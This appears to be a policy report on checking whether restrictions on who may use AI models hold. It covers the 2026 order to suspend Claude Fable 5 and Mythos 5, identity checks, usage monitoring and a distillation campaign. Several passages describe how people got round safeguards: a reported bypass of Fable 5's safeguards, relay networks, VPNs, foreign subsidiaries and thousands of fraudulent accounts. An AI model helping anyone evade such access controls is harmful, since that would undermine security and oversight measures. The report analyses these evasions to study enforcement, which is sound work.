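# Verifying That Access Restrictions on AI Models Hold Downstream

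## What an access restriction is and what would count as evidence that it holds

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

An access restriction is a developer's stated limit on who may use an AI model, from where, for what purpose and in which version, or on who may hold a copy of its weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer. Most customers of the large American developers never get a copy and instead use an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to a model on the provider's machines. Most restrictions depend on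 this arrangement, because a provider that runs the model can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or close the account it came from.

Developers restrict access for several reasons. Some models are dangerous if misused. Anthropic, for example, rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. National security is a second, overlapping reason. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can compel the companies they control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. Developers also want to prevent distillation, which means training one model on a stronger one's outputs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) give a safety reason for banning this, which is that the copy can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. Developers also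 have a commercial reason to prevent it, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* ban using Claude to build competing products. The law requires some restrictions, such as those under US sanctions and export controls.

How much leakage is tolerable depends on the reason for the restriction. A single sale to a sanctioned company may be an offence, and a single capable attacker with Mythos 5 could do serious harm. If the restriction is meant to prevent distillation, a few small accounts that slip through matter less, because distillation usually takes a great many outputs.

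### One request and the five parties behind it

An engineer at a contractor might type a question into a document-search tool that her employer licenses from a software firm. The firm built the tool on Anthropic's Claude, which it rents through Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that hosts other companies' models. AWS is a cloud platform and also an authorised reseller, because it sells access to Claude under contract with Anthropic. The software firm is an integrator, because it builds the model into its own product. The engineer is the end user.

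Anthropic made the model and wrote the rules, but it sees very little of how the model is used when customers use it through AWS. AWS copies each developer's model into accounts run by the Bedrock team. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so according to AWS's *Data protection*, they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and the answers to them. What Anthropic knows about the software firm depends on what AWS or the firm passes on. Anthropic can still withdraw a model from a cloud, as it did in June, but that cuts off every customer on that cloud. It could check and enforce its rules more easily if it sold access directly. Direct customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts and must cooperate when Anthropic asks them to verify who they are and how they use the service. Anthropic may suspend them if it reasonably believes that they or their users are breaking the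 rules.

AWS knows the software firm as an account holder, with a bill and a contact address. It scans traffic for abuse using classifiers, which are programs that label text by type of harm. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when the classifiers flag something, AWS may write to that address to ask for an explanation, and may suspend a customer that does not answer. The model's developer may get anonymised figures from the classifiers.

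Whether anyone keeps the text itself depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the text for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days on its own systems, where AWS staff may review it but Anthropic may not. AWS keeps no text for Claude Opus 4.8. Customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards program are exempt from retention even for the Fable models, but this exemption is scheduled to end on 31 December 2026.

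Other clouds divide the work differently. A customer that wants Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google's platform has to let Google share the retained prompts and answers with Anthropic, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, while customers sign in through Microsoft's identity system, according to Microsoft. So the statement "Anthropic monitors Fable for misuse" could be true of one cloud and mostly false of another. The companies may also disagree about the terms. Microsoft balked when Anthropic announced 30-day retention for Fable 5 on its own service and on other companies' platforms, as PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

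The software firm has contracts and invoices with its own customers, so it knows who the contractor is. AWS generally does not, because the contractor's requests arrive under the firm's credentials, mixed with those of the firm's other customers. The firm can also keep its own logs. For example, Google Cloud's *Request-response logging* explains that customers on Google's platform can save samples of requests and responses, including those for Claude, to a database table. The firm can also cut off the contractor without affecting its other customers, which neither Anthropic nor AWS can easily do.

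The developer's rules formally apply to everyone downstream. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, covers customers of clouds and resellers, and the end users of products that use Claude. But the developer may never have reviewed the firm between it and the end user. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required intermediaries to get its approval if they give third parties direct access to its models (*November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026). It does not require approval merely because an application uses a model to power its features, as the document-search tool does.

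The contractor knows its engineers' names and which office they work in, and it usually controls their logins too. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) say that a ChatGPT Enterprise customer's administrators can add, remove and suspend users and view logs of their activity. The engineer is last in the chain, and only she knows for certain who is typing and why. She can't cut off anyone's access, but she can share her password with a friend.

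The party that knows the users best is therefore furthest down the chain from the company that made the promise about them, and every party in between earns money from the traffic.

### Five kinds of restriction

Developers and governments limit access along five lines, and one model can be subject to all of them at once.

- By person or owner. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*.
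- By place. Anthropic does not serve people in regions missing from its list of supported ones, and China is missing from it, as EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).
- By purpose. OpenAI prohibits the use of its services for weapons development, and it allows intelligence and police work only after a review.
- By model version or safeguard level. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model; Anthropic sold the heavily safeguarded Fable to the public and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.
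- By who holds the weights. Most Chinese laboratories publish theirs, but in mid-2026 China's commerce ministry spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

Each of these limits requires different evidence. A login can establish a partner's identity fairly well. Purpose can be judged only from what people ask and what they later do with the answers, and that later use may not be logged. To verify the version limit, the developer has to show which model, with which safeguards, answered which customer. The other four limits depend on control of the weights. Once an outsider has a working copy, the developer can't close an account to stop its use or monitor its traffic, so those limits remain only as licence terms.

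### Three kinds of evidence, applied to one rule

Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether a control is well designed and whether staff carry it out. Access restrictions require a third kind of evidence because outsiders try to get around them. Design evidence shows that a control exists and would work if staff followed it as written. Operating evidence shows that staff did follow it over a stated period. Outcome evidence measures how much forbidden access took place despite the control.

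A fairly simple test case is a rule against serving companies with majority owners in an unsupported country. Anthropic adopted a version of it in September 2025, barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions. The wording that took effect on 12 November 2026 also covers companies controlled by people or organisations in such a region, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). The rule is not an industry standard. OpenAI and Google both confirmed in July 2026 that they supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*), which would breach Anthropic's rule.

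Design evidence for this rule would start with the text and then cover the procedure: who asks new customers about their owners, which company registers staff check the answers against, and what happens when the ownership trail ends in a country that keeps its registers secret. The procedure also needs to specify how to calculate ownership. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the parent 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the Dublin firm, which is below the threshold. If staff instead go tier by tier, the parent controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the firm is over the threshold. Anthropic's rule covers control as well as ownership, so it ought to catch this customer, but a sign-up form that asks only for a percentage might not. An assessor could find such a gap in an afternoon by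 testing the procedure on a few invented companies. The assessor would also want to see what the rule requires of AWS and of the software firm, since Anthropic's checks on its own sign-ups don't cover customers who get access through either of them.

Operating evidence would consist of records, such as a dated ownership check for every business account opened between January and June, with the supporting documents, the decision, and the name of the person who made it. An auditor would sample the files and count those that are incomplete. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* already offers customers a roughly similar type of report, SOC 2 Type II, in which an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. But SOC 2 is chiefly a standard for security and data handling, so these reports may not cover ownership checks.

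Forbidden access can be widespread even when the records are perfect. Staff may have checked every file, but customers may have supplied false documents, or a nominee may hold the shares. The checks never covered the contractor behind the software firm. Breaches can also be rare despite sloppy records, if hardly anyone from the excluded countries tried to get in.

Outcome evidence requires investigating who the customers actually are. One way would be to draw several hundred business accounts at random from all those active on a given day and have outside investigators trace the owners from scratch. If 1% had majority owners in China, that would estimate the breach rate, with a margin of error, among accounts the developer can list. Customers behind resellers and integrators would have to be checked separately, using the resellers' own lists. Counting accounts can also understate the breach,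 because a single account may be a relay, a server that pools accounts and resells access without permission, with thousands of people using it. For a restriction meant to stop distillation, the share of output that went to forbidden users would be more useful to a regulator than the share of accounts.

### What a policy and a ban count leave out

When developers speak publicly about their restrictions, they mostly cite the text of the policy and the number of accounts they have closed. The text is weak design evidence, and it is compatible with any breach rate from zero to 100 per cent.

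The ban count looks more like a measurement. Call the number of rightly banned accounts *D*, and let *s* be the share of all violating accounts that the developer manages to catch. The total number of violators is then *D*/*s*, and the number still at large is *D*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Suppose a developer with two million accounts reports 1,000 bans. If it catches 90% of violators, there were about 1,111 of them and 111 remain, or roughly one account in 18,000. If it catches 5%, there were 20,000 and 19,000 remain, which is nearly one in a hundred. The announcement would read the same in both cases. A rise in bans from one year to the next is no easier to interpret, since it could come from better detection or from more violators. (Some of the 1,000 may also have been innocent.)

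A developer cannot get the missing quantity, *s*, from its own detection system, because that system did not detect the violators who escaped. Measuring *s* requires an independent source of known violators, such as testers who have permission to try to get in, so that someone can count how many of them the system catches. After Anthropic's new wording took effect in November 2026, EconoTimes reported that some users described account closures following checks of their Chinese passports, while others said they could still use Claude. These anecdotes are consistent with almost any value of *s*.

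Regulators have other reasons to want more than a developer's word. The developer is paid by the customers it is supposed to turn away, and it chooses what to count and when to publish. On some routes it cannot see the users it is making claims about. Outsiders also keep finding things that the official account omits. For example, *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) described well over ten thousand relay servers that hide the identity of users in China. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way round Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* cited thousands of hours of testing in support of those safeguards and called the known bypasses minor.

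Self-reports still have some value, though more as evidence of leaks than of their absence, because a company seldom gains by admitting that its restriction failed. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that companies from restricted regions were continuing to use its services, partly through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. There was good reason to believe this, even though the admission helped to justify a stricter rule that Anthropic was announcing at the time. The announcement did not include the number of such companies.

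## Checking who the customer is

US law requires banks to identify their customers, to make money laundering harder. AI developers have copied these know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The law does not apply to AI developers, as the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, noted in *The Fable Fiasco*. Each developer decides whom to check, what to ask for and when to ask again.

### The schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic

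In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring customers who wanted its most advanced models through the API to verify their organisation with a government ID. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. It has since tightened the limit, and under the rules in force in autumn 2026, a person can verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI may require an identity check, a business check or both, depending on the product.

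In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for people who do security work. A programmer who wants to fix vulnerabilities in some code and an attacker who wants to exploit them can make the same request to find them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as the reason for checking who is asking. In April the company announced it would extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and offer vetted users a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware key.

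Anthropic adopted its ownership rule in September 2025 and announced document checks the following April. The checks are run through Persona Identities, an outside company that also works for OpenAI. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to demand proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", as Gizmodo reported in *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. Those circumstances include routine account checks and requests for certain capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An Anthropic engineer said in June that the change affected only a small subset of users. If so, Anthropic knows little more about most of its users than their email address, internet address and what they entered when signing up.

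### From the passport to the hardware key

Suppose the software firm from the earlier example rents its model directly from the developer, which puts the firm through a full check. The firm's technical director photographs her passport with her phone and then takes a selfie, which the checking company compares with the passport portrait. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the original document and don't accept scans or screenshots, so a stolen picture of a passport should not be enough.

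If the check works as intended, it proves that someone resembling the portrait had the document that day, but not that the same person will use the account. Verified identities are traded, so the rightful owner of a genuine passport may pass the check and then sell the account. The check may not establish nationality either, because both companies accept driving licences, and most US states do not record citizenship on them, as Gizmodo noted.

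Limiting each person to one account makes large-scale abuse more expensive. In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using around 25,000 fake accounts, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). If each account had required a different face and document, the operators would have had to recruit, buy or forge that many identities.

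The developer next has to match the director to her firm. OpenAI may ask for the firm's legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, compare them with public registers, and require proof that she is authorised to act for the firm. Anthropic asks for the firm's name, address and registration number, plus the representative's ID. These checks establish that the firm exists and that a real person has taken responsibility for the account. When OpenAI's scheme began, the research company Forrester expected that tying each developer to a single client organisation would also make organisations easier to vet (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*).

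But the firm may employ 200 programmers, who all get access once the director's passport is checked. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, criticised OpenAI's scheme to IT Brew in 2025 for verifying organisations and not individual users. The check also reveals little about the contractor that buys the firm's search tool. OpenAI requires accurate information about a customer's activities or intended use, but it relies on the customer to supply it.

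Next, someone at the developer, or a program, screens the firm by looking up its owners and comparing the names of the firm, its owners and its director with sanctions lists. OpenAI discloses only that its review may include "compliance or risk screening". For Anthropic's ownership rule, staff also have to trace the shareholdings. The information Anthropic tells organisations to have ready does not include their owners, so staff would have to ask separately or search using the registration number. A clean result means that the search found no forbidden owner in the records on that date, so it is only as reliable as those records.

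A hardware key is meant to keep the account with the person who passed the ID check. It is a small device that plugs into a laptop or communicates with a phone at close range. When the director registers it, the device generates a secret number, which stays inside, and a matching public number, which goes to OpenAI. At each login, OpenAI sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the secret number, and OpenAI checks the signature against the public number. A thief who has only her password cannot produce the signature. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* treats the key as a separate control, which protects the account after the ID check has linked a person to it. OpenAI still can't tell who is holding the key, so if the director gives a colleague the device and its PIN, the colleague's login looks ordinary.

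Automated use is harder to protect because no one is there to touch a hardware key each time a program sends an API request. Requiring the key for every request would prevent OpenAI's customers from automating their work. But if OpenAI asks for it only once, an attacker who steals the session afterwards can continue without the key, as Forrester pointed out in *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*.

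All of this describes the firm as it was when it applied. A Chinese company could buy it a month later, or the director could resign and leave her login to her successor. OpenAI occasionally asks existing users for ID and makes no exceptions, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, and Anthropic can also ask for it during its routine account checks. Neither company has committed to a timetable on its help pages, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone has rechecked a two-year-old approval. A customer that fails OpenAI's organisation verification keeps whatever access it already had, so the check only controls access to newer products.

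### The June 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which its sign-up form did not ask for. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials then learned that the Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic answered that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, set out both accounts and judged the facts murky.

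The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Lawyers disputed whether using a model remotely is an export, but Anthropic complied and had turned off both models by midnight.

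Anthropic could not have complied by blocking foreign internet addresses. US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. A block based on location would have missed the engineer in San Francisco, and the one in Paris could have got around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

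Anthropic was almost certainly right that it could not check everyone's nationality that night. The company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and checking even 100 million of them in 90 minutes would have meant more than 18,000 checks a second. With a few weeks, it could have readmitted users who showed a US passport. But that would have shut out the many permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum who hold only foreign passports, even though the order did not cover them. Rozenshtein's account implies that permanent residents are not foreign persons under the export rules, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the same of refugees and people granted asylum.

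Even if Anthropic had checked every account holder correctly, it would not have checked the people using the models through business accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which foreign employees and contractors could use the models, including through internal tools and automated agents that send requests on their behalf (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Only the customer could identify these people, and Anthropic would have had to trust the customer's list. The R Street Institute said that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

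The shutdown brought quick protests. By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued to have the order annulled (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada.

Unfounded reports also circulated that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with compulsory identity checks and nationality controls on the major clouds. Both models were still off on 22 June, when Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy that had published the story, withdrew it in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026).

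The first real relief came on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order. The government now checked organisations instead of individuals, so a foreign engineer at any organisation on its short approved list could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, without an individual licence. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce had concluded that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Such a list is far easier to audit than every user's nationality, but it relies on each partner to control its own logins.

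On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard against the Amazon researchers' method. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

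None of the reported terms requires Anthropic to find out its users' nationality. Anthropic's list of its commitments covers early access for government testers, information about safeguards, joint research and a common industry standard. Anthropic does run identity checks, but it announced them before the order and described them as unrelated to the Fable and Mythos rollout. So the settlement ended the nationality restriction without anyone having shown that a developer can block only foreign nationals. For 18 days Anthropic had complied by turning Fable 5 off for everyone, which was easy to verify because any customer could try the model.

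Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. The settlement also covered only these two models, so the government could issue a similar order against another developer, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warned. A developer without nationality records would then face the same choice Anthropic faced in June.

### Ant Group, ByteDance and the ownership rule

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that several Chinese companies were using Claude despite Anthropic's rule against companies controlled from unsupported regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* had already listed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the companies the rule seemed likely to affect. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, including five ByteDance employees for its account of that company. In its published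 reply, Anthropic restated its policy and described its efforts at detection, but did not dispute the details.

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to Ant's Singapore entity (OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*). Anthropic had written the rule for this kind of case. A check of the business register alone would find a real company in a supported country, but an ownership check should find the parent, since Ant is well known. Perhaps nobody checked the owners, or somebody did and missed the link. The accounts might also be older than the rule, in which case only a later re-check would have caught them. The reports do not establish which explanation is right, and each would need a different fix.

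ByteDance let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions instead of providing accounts, and they connected through VPNs. An ownership check cannot catch this, because Anthropic's customer is an individual with no shareholders. A document check would give Anthropic the customer's name and photo, but a passport does not show who employs the holder or reimburses her. The check might still help enforce the separate rule on location if the document showed a Chinese address. A Chinese passport alone would not prove that its holder was in China, since many Chinese citizens live in countries that Anthropic serves.

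Other Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries to get Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Those subsidiaries are Microsoft's customers, so Anthropic depends on Microsoft to check who owns them.

The same reports noted that these practices broke Anthropic's terms of service but apparently no US or Chinese law. A subsidiary that got caught would lose its account but could try another route without risking prosecution. The rule gave Anthropic grounds to close such accounts, which it would have lacked before September 2025 for a company properly registered in Singapore. But by July 2026 the rule was very weak evidence that Chinese-controlled companies were shut out, because companies of this size had gained access by at least three routes. Journalists had discovered this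 by talking to employees.

Document checks have not closed off access for individuals either. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, an Anthropic spokesman listed identity verification among the company's tools, but the magazine's reporters met academics and engineers in China who still preferred Claude to domestic models.

### Privacy, exclusion and cost

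The most common complaint about identity checks is about privacy. When OpenAI launched its scheme in 2025, a developer objected in the forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement* that a partner company could go bankrupt and auction off people's biometric data, or lose it to hackers. Persona drew particular criticism early in 2026, after researchers found that it had been comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. Discord, a chat platform, then dropped its plan to use Persona for age checks.

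Anthropic replies that Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, and that nobody uses it to train models. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic staff can view them there, for example to decide an appeal, but do not copy them. Persona must delete data within limits that Anthropic sets. Deletion protects users but weakens the operating evidence, because an auditor re-examining a sample of last year's approvals might find a recorded "pass" and no document to compare it with. The developer could keep a dated log of the checks it ran and their results without keeping the images, but the auditor would then have to trust the original comparison.

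Checks also shut out legitimate customers. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries on its list. If its system rejects someone, staff cannot override the result, and the company will not explain the decision in detail, although some applicants can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form to request a staff review. Hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries, and people with limited dexterity or poor sight may struggle to use them, as Forrester observed.

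The keys cost money too, and large customers have to ship them to staff and replace lost ones. OpenAI has arranged special prices with one manufacturer, Yubico, though members may use any compatible key. For those who enrol, OpenAI also permanently disables account recovery by email and text message, which thieves exploit. Members must register a second passkey, which may be software, alongside the hardware one, but a researcher who loses both could be locked out.

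The usual answer to these objections is to match the check to the capability the customer wants. OpenAI already does this to some extent: a member of Trusted Access for Cyber who does not register a hardware key returns to standard access and can still use ChatGPT. The main benefit is that fewer honest people are turned away. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants would lock out a million people if a developer imposed it on 100 million users, but only 50 if the developer limited it to 5,000 security researchers who want a more permissive model, and a person could review each case. OpenAI argues that such checks can even widen access, because filters that treat everyone as a possible attacker get in the way of honest defenders.

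Just Security proposed a similar scale for employees of AI laboratories. Most would need only an immigration status check and a search of sanctions and similar lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would undergo a closer review of their foreign contacts, and the few who can move the weights would face the strictest vetting. The proposal borrows from US arms export rules, under which employers look at travel, business ties and continuing contact with foreign officials rather than denying access because of nationality alone. A laboratory can vet its staff this way, and perhaps a few hundred trusted customers at considerable expense, but hardly the general public.

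Identity checks that get stricter as customers request riskier capabilities suit restrictions on dangerous capabilities. They do much less to enforce rules about where customers are and who owns them, because those rules apply to every account, including the cheapest. An engineer at ByteDance who wants help with ordinary programming may never ask for anything that triggers a request for her passport. Anthropic reportedly asks for documents when an account looks suspicious, but it first has to notice a sign such as a computer clock set to Chinese time.

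## Watching how the model is used

Developers look for such signs by monitoring accounts after customers open them. A usage policy may ban training a rival model on the model's answers, for example, but a customer can accept the policy and then ignore it. If the developer finds out at all, it is usually by looking at the account's traffic.

### From a flagged request to a closed account

Suppose again that the software firm rents its model directly from the developer. When a request arrives, a classifier scores the text for signs of a banned use, and another may score the answer as the model produces it. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. The system can log the time, the account, the score, the classifier's version and the action taken. An auditor can sample a few hundred log entries, rerun the stored text through the same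 version of the classifier, and check that the scores match and the right action followed. Without the text, the auditor can only confirm that the entries exist.

Many violations don't show in any single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One such request is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Software can search for these patterns later by comparing accounts. It should record the date of each search, the rule it applied and the accounts it flagged, so that an auditor can rerun the search if the developer still has the logs.

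Investigators compare payment methods, internet addresses and times of activity to work out whether a hundred accounts belong to one operator. These links can mislead, because a software firm's 200 programmers may also share a company card, an office network and working hours. Investigators should therefore record in the case file which links they relied on and which innocent explanations they ruled out.

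A human reviewer then reads some of the flagged material and decides what to do. An auditor can have a second reviewer decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first decisions, then count the disagreements. The auditor can also check timestamps, because a reviewer who closed each case in nine seconds probably read little of the material.

The developer may warn the customer, limit the account or close it, and the customer may appeal. The notices, the reasons and the results of appeals are easy to sample. But the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often these decisions are wrong, because many customers may not appeal. An operator with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest one closure, and an innocent person on a free plan may switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

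All these files were opened because of a flag, so they leave out any violator who never triggered one. The auditor therefore also needs a random sample of ordinary accounts.

### The 99% figure for Fable 5

Before restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the method that Amazon's researchers reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

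The 99% figure is a catch rate for one known technique. It does not cover techniques that nobody has reported yet, or show what share of all harmful requests gets through. Anthropic's announcement did not say how many attempts the test included or how much they varied. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is some outside support for the safeguards in general, but not for the 99% figure.

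A persistent user could also get past a 99% block rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. The later analysis should pick up dozens of blocked attempts from one account, and an auditor would want to see that somebody acts on them.

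Anthropic said the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how much more often. It already sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With the margin in place, a trick that gets only slightly past the classifier is likely to unlock something harmless. But a block rate is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every request would have a block rate of 100%.

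### Why most flags can be wrong

When violators are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly legitimate accounts. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 0.2%, or 20,000, are illicit. Its detector catches 95% of the illicit accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It then flags 19,000 illicit accounts and 99,800 legitimate ones (1% of 9.98 million), so only about 16% of the flagged accounts are illicit.

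If the developer closed every flagged account, it could announce 118,800 bans, but nearly 100,000 of those customers would be innocent. Having a person review each account for ten minutes would take 19,800 hours, or about a year of work for eleven people.

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose it catches 90% of illicit accounts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If the developer flags only accounts that fail both tests, it flags 17,100 illicit accounts and 998 legitimate ones, so about 94% of the flags are now correct. But it misses 2,900 illicit accounts instead of 1,000. In practice, the tests' mistakes often overlap. For example, using a VPN while travelling could make an honest customer fail both a location test and a test for shared internet addresses.

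The example takes the 95% catch rate as given, though a developer cannot read it off its own list of flagged accounts.

### The February 2026 disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model, violating its terms and regional restrictions.

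| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | Published grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways round politically sensitive questions | Metadata traced to specific researchers; accounts shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
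| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the public product roadmap |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the traffic. Accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges overall, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so volume alone would not have exposed most of them. Anthropic relied on signs of coordination between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent identical patterns of requests in sync. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

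Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In its accounts of the other two campaigns, Anthropic doesn't say whether it caught them in progress.

The laboratories had bought access through relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Closing an account therefore did not necessarily remove the user, and some of the 24,000 accounts may have served ordinary people as well as a laboratory.

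This mixing also weakens some of the evidence. A relay's ordinary customers would probably switch quickly to a new Claude model too, so the 24-hour switch does not by itself point to a laboratory. Metadata that leads to named researchers is much better evidence of who sent the requests, but it does not prove that the laboratory trained a model on the answers, which Anthropic inferred largely from their content and volume. The regional restriction failed either way, because people Anthropic meant to exclude used Claude on a large scale.

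DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Fortune (2026) raised the question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief that separates authorised from adversarial distillation. Companies routinely use the same technique to make cheaper versions of their own models, so a monitoring system has to establish who is distilling a model and whether they have permission.

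### Alibaba and the replies from China

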